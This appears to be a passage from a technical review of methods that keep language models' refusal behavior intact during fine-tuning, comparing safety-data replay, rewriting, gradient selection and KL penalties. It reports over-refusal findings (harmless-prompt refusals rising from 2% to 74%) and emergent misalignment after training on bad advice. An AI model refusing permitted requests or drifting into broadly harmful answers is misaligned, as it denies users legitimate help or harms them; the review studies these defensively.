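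| Dataset | MAUVE for requests | MAUVE for answers |
|---|---|---|
| GR-SAP | 0.455 | 0.646 |
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.252 | 0.249 |

The generated data is clearly closer to the original than the three public datasets are. Fang and colleagues call the query shift "minimal", but a score of 0.455 doesn't support that. Absolute MAUVE scores depend on a scaling constant that the researcher chooses, so the ranking is more informative than the scores themselves. MAUVE also isn't a KL divergence, and it can miss gaps that matter. If 5% of the developer's requests concern a subject that makes up only 0.01% of the generated ones, that subject alone would contribute 0.05 ln(0.05/0.0001), or about 0.31, to the query shift, but the gap might barely change MAUVE.

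To argue that the alignment residual is small, they cite the MAUVE score for answers and the capacity of large models to fit their training data. But the parent answers some of the generated requests unsafely. If the developer's data always refuses a request and the parent refuses it only 10% of the time, that request adds at least ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, to the residual before averaging. The residual is probably small for most requests and large for the difficult ones.

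A second theorem, adapted from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, bounds the loss of safety after fine-tuning. The bound has a term proportional to 1/λ, plus terms that grow with the mismatch in requests and answers. It supports the idea that more and better-matched safety data should help, but its constants are unknown, so a deployer can't use it to choose a ratio.

### Results on four models

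Fang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five tasks, three times each. Two of the tasks were mathematics, and the others were sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. They used the default ratio and measured the harmful response rate on requests from four safety datasets, with a guard model called WildGuard as the judge. These are the averages over all five tasks:

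| Safety data in the mixture | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, before fine-tuning | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | not available | not available | not available |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |

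On OLMo 2, GR-SAP did slightly better than the developer's own data, at 0.50% against 0.60%, but the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. The original data may even have had an advantage, since part of it came from the training splits of WildGuard's dataset and WildJailbreak, whose test splits supplied two of the four tests. However, OLMo 2's rate rose only from 0.60% to 0.95% with no safety data, so almost any reasonable set of refusals might have matched the original data. The comparison also used a version of OLMo 2 that Ai2 had trained only on example answers, without the later preference training, whose effects refusals may reproduce less well.

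The result for Llama 3 is much stronger. Fine-tuning without safety data raised the rate from 3.73% to 6.28%, and GR-SAP brought it down to 0.58%. Mistral improved even more in absolute terms, but it performed somewhat worse on the tasks. Its average accuracy on pronoun resolution was 73.1% with GR-SAP and 82.4% without, although the GR-SAP runs varied widely. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 56.9% to 52.7%. For most other combinations of model and task, accuracy fell by less than one point or rose.

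None of the five tasks contained harmful examples, so these results say nothing about contaminated data.

### Revision does most of the work

The most informative experiment in the paper adds the processing steps to Llama 3's data one at a time. Each filter below includes the ones above it.

| Safety data mixed into Llama 3's training | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| Raw generated examples | 5.91% |
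| With the predictability filter | 5.72% |
| With near-duplicates also removed | 6.24% |
| With off-topic requests also removed | 5.99% |
| All filters, unsafe answers excluded | 4.99% |
| All filters, unsafe answers revised | 0.58% |

The raw examples barely helped, and the filters made no clear difference, since the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 0.9 points for most of these rows. Excluding the unsafe answers lowered the rate by one point, while revising them lowered it by 5.4 points, nearly all of the total improvement.

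The proxy argument doesn't explain the result for Llama 3, because Fang and colleagues computed MAUVE on the raw examples, before any revision, and those examples left the rate at 5.91%. The approach that worked trained the model to refuse without the added instruction as it had refused with it, which is closer to self-distillation than to strict replay. The excluded and revised versions also differ in composition, because the sampling rule makes difficult cases up to half of the safety data in the revised version, while the excluded version has none.

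*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found much the same thing in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers took harmful prompts from a public dataset and told the model that each prompt was harmful and it should refuse. They then trained the model on its own refusals and its normal answers to harmless prompts. Their safety score averages three harmful response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B started at 19.6%. It scored 21.3% after training on answers that were already safe without the instruction, and 4.5% after training on the instructed refusals.

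The filter helps explain why the first version failed. It kept a harmful prompt only if five sampled answers were all safe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability α, the prompt survives with probability α⁵, which is 59% for α = 0.9 and 0.2% for α = 0.3. The training set therefore consisted almost entirely of prompts the model already answered safely.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, of all answer distributions containing only safe answers, the closest to the model's own is the model's distribution with its unsafe answers removed. Its KL divergence from the model is −ln α, where α is the probability that the model answers safely. This is 0.11 for α = 0.9 and 3.0 for α = 0.05, so easy examples, where α is high, require almost no change to the model. They can still help preserve refusal while training on the task data weakens it, but the experiment with Llama 3 suggests that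 this effect is small.

Revision can also fail. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation. After one attempt, 19.88% of the requests still had no answer that WildGuard accepted as a refusal. Retrying with up to four levels of increasingly firm instructions reduced this to 0.20%. The requests that fail at first may be the ones the model most needs to practice, so a deployer should check the revised answers and retry the failures before training. Revision also assumes that the parent can refuse when told to, which may not be true of a model with no safety training.

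#### The same guard filters the data and scores the result

WildGuard selects the answers that need revision and later scores the fine-tuned models, though it doesn't write the revised refusals. If it wrongly classifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, those answers stay in the training data, and the test also misses answers of that kind from the fine-tuned models. Lee and colleagues have the same problem with a different guard, Llama-Guard-3.

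Fang and colleagues compared the two guards on the four parents before fine-tuning. The guards' average harmful response rates agreed fairly well for Llama 3 (3.7% from WildGuard and 2.7% from Llama-Guard-3) but not for Mistral (37.3% and 23.6%). Using the same guard to build the data and score the model probably can't explain Llama 3's fall from 6.28% to 0.58%, because plain refusals are among the easiest answers to judge. It matters more for small differences and for Mistral's absolute rates. A deployer can avoid the problem by scoring the finished model with a guard that wasn't used to build the data.

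### Why more safety data can make things worse

Fang and colleagues tried ratios from 0 to 0.3 and found that harm usually fell as the ratio increased to 0.1, then rose again. When they trained Llama 3 on GSM8K, its harmful response rate on WildJailbreak was 0.86% at a ratio of 0.1 and 8.07% at 0.3. After training on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the rates were 0.62% and 4.54%. Even 8.07% is far below the 22.9% that Llama 3 reached on the same test without safety data. The theorem doesn't explain this rise, because its 1/λ term falls from 9 to about 2.3 as the ratio increases from 0.1 to 0.3.

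Fang and colleagues suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise and blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. A simpler possibility is that the difficult cases run out. GSM8K training used 7,168 examples, so an even split needs about 358 difficult cases at a ratio of 0.1 and 1,075 at 0.3. About 17,500 requests remain after the predictability filter. If Llama 3 answered 4% of them unsafely, close to its rate on the safety tests, there would be about 700 difficult cases before the other two filters removed any, which is enough for the smaller ratio but not the larger one. The actual share could be higher, because they say only that it is usually below 10%.

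Running out would not reduce the number of revised refusals, but it would lower their share of the safety data. In this example, the safety data at a ratio of 0.3 would contain 700 revised refusals and 1,450 easy answers. Some easy answers are refusals, but others are careful, harmless replies to requests that sound harmful, and training on many of those could teach the model to comply. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training on refusals alone, with no task data, cut the average harmful response rate on three general tests from 26.3% to 0.14%. A large share of safety data evidently doesn't raise harm by itself, at least in Qwen3-8B. Repeating the 0.3 experiment with revised refusals fixed at half of the safety data would distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, a deployer who wants a higher ratio should first generate more requests, so that the share of difficult cases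 stays the same.

### Public safety datasets as substitutes

A deployer could download a safety dataset instead of generating one. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the result depended heavily on the dataset. Aegis, one such dataset, reduced harm in three of the four models. On Mistral, it gave a slightly lower harm rate than GR-SAP (12.81% against 13.68%), with better accuracy on pronoun resolution and medical questions. On Qwen2.5, it was about one point worse than GR-SAP. Both differences are smaller than the variation between the Aegis runs, so neither method was clearly safer on these two models. GR-SAP was clearly better on Llama 3, and on OLMo 2 Aegis raised the harm rate from 0.95% to 2.53%.

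Adding BeaverTails made Llama 3 less safe, raising its rate to 31.60%, five times the rate without any safety data, even though Fang and colleagues had removed every answer labeled unsafe. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They divided safety examples into four types, by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, then added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. A dataset of "safe" answers may contain few of these refusals and many answers that comply.

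They tested this on BeaverTails itself. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers to about 3,000 of its harmful requests as refusals, which cost about $0.70, and compared these refusals with the answers that BeaverTails labels safe. The refusals gave lower attack success rates at every sample size. A deployer who wants to use BeaverTails should therefore keep its harmful requests and replace the answers with refusals.

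Spreading the examples over different kinds of harm also helps. Llama 2 7B's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.37 when its training included no safety examples. It was 1.48 with 150 randomly selected safety examples and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly across categories. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 and 0.53, so the spread mattered mostly when the set was small. GR-SAP's list of 38 topics provides a similar spread.

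Safety is harder to preserve when the fine-tuning data contains harmful examples, and adding a modest number of safe examples doesn't offset a similar number of harmful ones. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and added 500 safe examples from a public set. The model's harmful response rates were still 15.7%, 46.0% and 84.5% on three tests.

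### Refusals from a different model

Another option is to have a safer model write the refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models on them. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of prompts, but none of the three students became safer:

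| Student | Before | Trained on all o1-mini answers | Trained on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama 3 was not statistically significant, but the other two increases were. Part of the problem was how o1-mini answered. A separate judge model classified 57% of its answers as plain refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. Removing the boundary answers made Llama 3 and Qwen3 safer than they had been at the start, although Gemma still got worse. The boundary answers are safe when o1-mini gives them, but they seem to train weaker models to engage with sensitive requests, which those models do less carefully.

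These results don't show that refusals from another model are harmful in themselves, because the experiment had no control in which the students trained on their own refusals. Pham and colleagues also got good results with refusals from GPT-4o mini. The more consistent harm was to other abilities. All three students got worse at GSM8K, and training on only the plain refusals didn't prevent it. Llama 3 fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with all the answers and to 61.5% with only the plain refusals.

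Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by exchanging data between two models of similar size. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on refusals and harmless answers from Qwen3-1.7B improved its safety score by 14.3 points but worsened its reasoning. Training Qwen on DeepSeek's data cut its reasoning score by 22.6 points. However, self-generated data is not always safer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, training on 1,000 selected examples written by a larger model gave a safety score of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for the model's own data (lower is safer), but reasoning accuracy was three points lower.

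Distillation for other purposes can also weaken refusal. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that models systematically become less safe when developers train them on another model's answers to improve their reasoning. A deployer whose task data comes from a stronger model will probably need more protection.

### The cost in over-refusal

Plain refusals work best against harm, but they can also teach a model to refuse too much. Fang and colleagues measured task accuracy but not over-refusal. In one of their examples, Llama 3 generated a request to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel, and then agreed to help. They present this answer as unsafe and in need of correction, but many people would consider the request reasonable, and training on a revised answer would teach the model to refuse it.

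López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of political manipulation, and its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The same training nearly eliminated harmful answers on the general tests. Much of that apparent safety therefore came from refusing almost anything that sounded dangerous. GR-SAP's mixture is 90% task data, which should reduce these unnecessary refusals, but mathematics problems give a model little practice at answering harmless questions that sound harmful.

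Including harmless examples in the safety data reduces over-refusal. When Lee and colleagues did this, Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. In López-Ávila and colleagues' tests, over-refusal was 5.2% when the harmless answers came from the model itself and 15.2% when they came from another model. The same researchers also paired harmful requests with harmless ones on nearly the same subject, such as a request for propaganda with a factual question about an election. Adding about 5,000 of these harmless examples cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also lowered refusal of the harmful requests from 91.9% to 87.7%.

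## Choosing and rewriting task examples to stay close to the parent

A deployer can also try to preserve refusal by changing the task data instead of adding safety examples. Task answers that differ from the parent's usual way of answering seem to do the most damage, so the deployer can have the parent rewrite them in its own words, or leave out the examples that differ most. Neither approach adds refusals to the training data, so over-refusal should be less of a risk than with replay. But the data still contains no harmful requests, so any protection of refusal is a side effect.

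### Having the parent rewrite the answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, introduced response rewriting, which has four steps:

1. Prompt. The parent receives the task instruction and the dataset's own answer, labeled as a reference, and writes its own response using the reference as a guide.
2. Check. A program tests the new response. For mathematics, it extracts the final number and compares it with the reference.
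3. Replace. A response that passes replaces the original answer. If it fails, the original stays.
4. Train. The deployer runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the result, with prompts that no longer contain the reference.

In one example from GSM8K, Lisa, Jack and Tommy earned $60 washing cars. Lisa earned half, and Tommy earned half as much as Lisa. The problem is to find how much more Lisa earned than Tommy. The reference gives three short lines of arithmetic ($30, $15 and $15) and the final answer. Llama-2-7b-chat's version opens with "Here is the response:" and joins the first two calculations into one sentence. The program accepts the rewrite because both final answers are 15. If the rewrite had ended in 30, the program would have kept the reference.

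The arithmetic is the same, and the main change is in the opening. That change could still matter, because Qi and colleagues traced much of the early damage to unfamiliar first tokens, and the parent generated this opening itself.

Rewriting changes short answers more. When the prompt asks for three types of machine learning algorithms, Alpaca's reference answer is a single sentence, while the parent's version is a numbered list with a paragraph on each type. The results below suggest that rewriting does no harm, even though He and colleagues found that list answers weakened refusal in this same model. Perhaps this is because these lists are in the parent's own style.

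The check is much weaker outside mathematics. One published example, a rewritten explanation of Python slicing, contains errors that the original doesn't. According to the rewrite, `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list, when it returns only the second-to-last. Training on such answers could make a model less truthful, and a refusal test would not detect the change. In another example, the parent added an explanation after a function call, although the instruction asked for a single string. A deployer whose software runs the model's output directly would need a check that rejects such additions.

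Response rewriting requires only samples from the parent, so a customer of a fine-tuning API can use it.

### What rewriting preserved in Llama 2

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA and tested it on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench. They then repeated the test with adversarial suffixes, text added to a request to make a model comply. With the suffixes, the parent gave safe answers 88.9% of the time.

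| Training data | Safe answers, ordinary training | Safe answers, rewritten data | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.8% | 65.6% | 32% |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 58.1% | 78.1% | 65% |
| Dolly | 26.5% | 72.7% | 74% |
| Alpaca | 52.7% | 86.2% | 93% |
| OpenHermes (mostly written by GPT-4) | 61.5% | 87.5% | 95% |

Without the suffixes, the differences were smaller. Rewriting raised the share of safe answers from 82.1% to 87.1% after GSM8K training and from 81.7% to 96.4% after Dolly training, compared with 99.8% for the parent. Rewriting didn't reduce what the model learned from GSM8K. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 29.4% before training, 31.9% after ordinary training, and 34.4% after training with rewriting.

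Rewriting helped least on GSM8K, possibly because the rewritten solutions were too similar to the references to make much difference. But longer training could explain the result equally well, since the GSM8K runs used the whole training set for five passes, while the Dolly and Alpaca runs used 2,000 examples for two.

The scoring probably favors rewriting. Yang and colleagues counted safe answers by keyword matching, which misses refusals in new wording, and a model trained on its parent's wording is more likely to keep the stock refusal phrases. Phrasing probably doesn't explain all of the 46-point difference on Dolly, but it might explain the 11-point difference on GSM8K.

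These results are mostly of historical interest now. The newest model in the paper is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers trained on function calls. Without suffixes, it answered safely 95.6% of the time before this training, 88.9% after ordinary training and 92.1% after training on rewritten data. With suffixes, the model trained on rewritten data answered safely 96.2% of the time, more often than without them, so the fixed suffixes must have been a weak attack on Llama 3.

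Yang and colleagues think rewriting helps because it keeps the fine-tuned model close to the parent. As they increased the share of rewritten answers, the model's responses became more similar to the parent's and its safety improved. But they measured similarity on the AdvBench prompts, nearly all of which the parent refuses, so being similar to the parent there is almost the same as refusing. The result doesn't show that staying close to the parent on the fine-tuning task preserves refusals.

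### Whether closeness on the task prevents forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the more useful version of the idea. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and a reward makes the correct ones more likely. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Their explanation is that forgetting depends on

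E[KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))],

where π₀ is the parent, π is the fine-tuned model, and the average runs over prompts x from the new task. If this is right, a deployer with access to the logits can estimate forgetting from the task prompts alone.

Their cleanest evidence comes from a small image network, which they trained to recognize both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned only to tell even digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

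The digit task also shows why the choice among correct answers might matter. Suppose that for some image the network assigns a probability of 60% to "4", 20% to "8", and 20% to the odd digits combined. Labeling the image "8" every time would be correct, but the KL divergence of that label from the network's prediction is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Labeling it "4" three-quarters of the time and "8" the rest keeps the network's proportions between the two and lowers the divergence to ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, the minimum for labels that are always even.

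When the researchers computed the closest correct labels and used them for ordinary supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In this setting, choosing better answers was enough to reduce forgetting, without changing the training method. Response rewriting applies roughly the same principle, although an answer the parent writes when given a reference may still be one it would rarely write without it.

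*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this carries over to language models. The researchers sampled five answers per prompt from the parent before training, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on those. These answers are close to the ideal labels in the digit experiment, but training on them still caused heavy forgetting. After Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on MMLU questions this way, its average on other tests fell by 14.0 points. It fell by 11.9 points after training on answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, even though that moved the model further from the parent (a KL divergence of 9.2, compared with 3.0 for its own answers). With reinforcement learning, it fell by only 0.5 points.

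Across the models, methods and datasets Chen and colleagues tested, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which means a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. This isn't directly comparable with the 71% in *RL's Razor*, which comes from a curve, and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Still, a low divergence on the task doesn't prove that the model has kept its other behavior.

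When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the current model at the start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the new task was similar to or better than with ordinary training. Text sampled from the model in its current state is called on-policy data. Repeated training on one fixed set of samples may make those answers far more probable than they were in the parent, which would explain why the parent's own answers weren't enough. If so, a deployer who rewrites the task data once and then trains for many passes will lose some of the benefit.

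Neither paper shows that closeness protects refusal. For language models, *RL's Razor* measured forgetting on six benchmarks of general ability and TruthfulQA-style accuracy, none of which contains harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but reported them only as part of an average over five tests. In one run the average fell by 3.0 points, which could mean a loss of 7.5 points on each safety test and none on the others, or no loss on either safety test.

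### Learning from a demonstration-guided copy

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model in both roles and generates fresh samples throughout training. It calls its method SDFT, a name Yang and colleagues had already given to a different method. A clearer name for the 2026 method is demonstration-conditioned self-distillation.

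For each task prompt x, the student writes an answer y without help. The teacher has the same prompt plus a demonstration c, which is the dataset's answer. It doesn't write anything. Instead, it computes how probable each possible next token would be at every point in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)),

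although in practice the opposite direction of the divergence worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher also changes during training and the parent is no longer a fixed reference point.

The method depends on the demonstration improving the model without changing it much. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call for 42% of requests on its own and for 100% with the demonstration. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the parent, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning. The trained student could end up further from the parent than the teacher is.

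Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a student on a fixed set of answers written by the teacher, which is nearly the same as response rewriting. This gave better tool-use accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than learning from fresh samples. The comparison covered only accuracy on the new task, so it doesn't show which approach causes less forgetting. The full method, which learns from fresh samples, took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs control over the training loop, which a customer of a fine-tuning API usually lacks.

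Their evidence on forgetting is encouraging but contains no refusal test. The benchmarks are the same six as in *RL's Razor*, and they found no significant loss on them after training on a single task. One practical detail might matter for refusal. The students sometimes copied openings such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, so the researchers left the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. This also removes the direct pressure on the tokens where refusals begin. They did it to fix the style, however, and did not measure its effect on safety. (The teacher can also receive a safety instruction instead of a demonstration, as in Erichson and Dong (2026), *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, which is closer to a repair method.)

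The results conflict for reasoning models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions and raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. But Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models on mathematics with full solutions as demonstrations, and all five got worse on competition problems. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. With a larger teacher, the same model scored 39.2% when the teacher was not given the solutions and 35.0% when it was.

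The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed to reason at length. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. A teacher that already has the solution has little need to reconsider, and it penalized words such as "wait" and "maybe" where a teacher without the solution had supported them. The trained models then checked their work less often and expressed doubt less often, even after accounting for their shorter answers. Kaur and colleagues did not test whether the models also became less likely to express uncertainty in their final answers, but a deployer who cares about honesty should check.

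### When the parent cannot produce the answer

These methods all assume that the parent can write something close to the desired answer, at least with help. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can't by training models on news from after the models' training data ended, about which the models could answer almost no questions.

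| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Demonstration-conditioned, own samples | Demonstration-conditioned, reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5% | 36.8% | 10.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0% | 35.5% | 7.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3% | 48.3% | 5.8% | 45.8% |

If the student has no information about an event, it generates a wrong answer, and the teacher can only give feedback on the tokens in that answer. Zhu and colleagues' own method, in the last column, avoids this by comparing the student's and teacher's predictions on the reference answer instead. Ordinary training pushes the probability of every reference token toward 100%, but this teacher leaves some probability for reasonable alternatives, such as "mass" where the reference has "weight".

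Shenfeld and colleagues had reported the opposite for new facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned about natural disasters of 2025 better with their method than with ordinary training (89% against 80%). Their model was larger than two of the three above, and model size mattered on a science task, where their method did worse than ordinary training with a 3B model but better with 7B and 14B models, by four and seven points. They also tuned the settings for each method separately, whereas Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for all. The method may therefore work better for new knowledge than the table suggests, but it will probably work poorly with a small model.

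Training along the reference answer does little to prevent forgetting. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 64.4% on five general benchmarks before the news training, 57.9% after training with this method, and 57.4% after ordinary training. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6% to about 36.5% with either method. The version that trained on its own samples scored 53.9%, but it hardly learned the news. Zhu and colleagues didn't test refusal either.

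Missing knowledge is less of a problem for response rewriting, because the parent can restate facts given in the reference answer. Rewriting fails when the parent can't interpret the reference well enough to restate it, as might happen with an unfamiliar language or notation. It also fails when the deployer wants answers unlike the parent's. For example, if the task calls for one-word labels and the parent expands each into a paragraph, the rewritten examples no longer teach the short format the deployer wanted.

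When the parent's rewrite gets the answer wrong, the check restores the original answer. These examples are probably the riskiest, because their answers tend to differ most from what the parent would write. If 40% of rewrites fail, 40% of the data is ordinary task data. Dropping the failures would avoid this but would also remove the hardest examples.

The rule of restoring the original answer when a rewrite fails is dangerous if the task data contains harmful answers. Yang and colleagues used only harmless datasets, but if the parent refuses to rewrite a harmful answer, a program that treats the refusal as a failed rewrite will put the harmful answer back. A deployer should discard such examples or keep the refusal.

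### Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients

Selection doesn't require the parent to write anything. Bach and colleagues keep the original answers and train only on examples that call for a moderate change to the model. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68%.
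2. For each remaining example, it computes the gradient norm G = ‖∇L(x, y; θ)‖, a measure of how strongly that example would change the weights.
3. It trains on the examples closest to the median norm, up to a fifth of the original batch.

In a batch of 100 examples, about 68 remain after the first step, and the model trains on 20. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead preserved refusal better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

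Bach and colleagues trained three models on Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. They used a guard model to judge the answers to AdvBench and averaged the harmful response rate over all four stages.

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Fifth with moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
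| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random fifth is the fairer comparison, because training on less data does less damage no matter which examples are kept. Compared with it, selection still cut the rate by roughly half or more. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, Llama's rate was 5.0% with selection and 17.2% with a random fifth. Average task performance was within a point of ordinary training for Llama and better than ordinary training for the two Qwen models. Training took 1.5 times as long.

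Limiting the size of each update doesn't achieve the same thing. With gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set norm, Qwen2.5's rate was still 31.2%. A KL penalty toward the parent did no better in this test, at 33.5%. Both results suggest that the direction of the large gradients contributes to the harm, as well as their size.

The order of the tasks mattered about as much as the selection. Bach and colleagues found that with selection, Llama's harmful response rate was 18.3% when GSM8K came second, 1.0% when it came third, and 0.8% when it came last. Training on a random fifth of the examples gave 7.8% with GSM8K third and 15.5% with it last. Selection was better in every order they tried, but a deployer can't assume that the rate from one order will hold for another.

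Large gradients come mostly from short answers, so the method depends on the dataset also having longer ones, as Dolly does. If a deployer is training a classifier and every answer is a single label, choosing examples from the middle of the range can't remove the mismatch. Rewriting would remove it only by producing answers the deployer doesn't want. Such a deployer needs replay or a constraint on the training itself.

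## Matching the parent's output probabilities during training

Rewriting or selecting task examples keeps a model close to its parent only indirectly, through the data. A deployer who controls the training loop can instead add a penalty to the loss that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the parent's. This doesn't require the developer's alignment data. But the penalty directly protects behavior only on the prompts and tokens where the deployer compares the two models, and the main methods differ mostly in which prompts and tokens those are.

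### The penalty and its cost

The usual loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ E[KL(p_parent(·|x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ p_θ(·|x, y₁ … y_{t−1}))],

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average E runs over the prompts x and the answer positions t where the deployer compares the models. The parent's weights stay frozen. When training starts the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero.

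With LoRA, matching the parent's probabilities doesn't require a second model in memory. The same weights act as the new model with the low-rank addition switched on and as the parent with it switched off. For a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each, this saves 16 GB. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement. For each batch, the program runs the same text through the model twice, once with the addition and once without, and compares the probabilities. The run without the addition needs no gradients, so it adds some time but little memory.

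Papers differ on the direction of the divergence. KL(parent‖new) is large when the new model has nearly stopped doing something the parent often did, while KL(new‖parent) is large when the new model often does something the parent almost never did. Both can increase when the new model refuses less, but their values differ, so a λ that works for one may be too high or too low for the other.

### What a penalty on task prompts can miss

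Suppose the probability of refusing a certain harmful request falls from 0.95 to 0.60 during fine-tuning. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the divergence of the parent from the new model is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.33 nats.

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. The divergence in the other direction is about 0.56 nats. Either value would produce a clear training signal to undo the change.

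On a mathematics problem, the parent might refuse one time in 1,000 and the new model one time in 2,000. The refusal rate has halved, but the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats, about 1,700 times smaller than in the previous example. A deployer who computes the penalty only on mathematics problems could therefore lose much of the model's refusal behavior without the penalty rising noticeably.

The example ignores indirect protection. The same weights produce the answers to both kinds of prompt, so keeping the mathematics answers close to the parent's also limits what else can change. Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting elsewhere, which supports this idea. But their finding may not apply when a penalty is what keeps the model close. Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, and the trade-off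 between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning already keeps a model fairly close to its parent, so the penalty may have added little. In supervised fine-tuning, Bach and colleagues' KL penalty lowered Qwen2.5's harmful response rate only slightly.

A penalty on task prompts works much better when the task data contains the bad behavior. Kaczér and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one domain at a time, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to that domain. After training on bad legal advice, 25.3% of its answers were misaligned. With a KL penalty on the same training data (λ = 0.1), the rate was 2.2%. For bad medical advice, the rate was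 19.8% without the penalty and 1.6% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, and none measures refusal.

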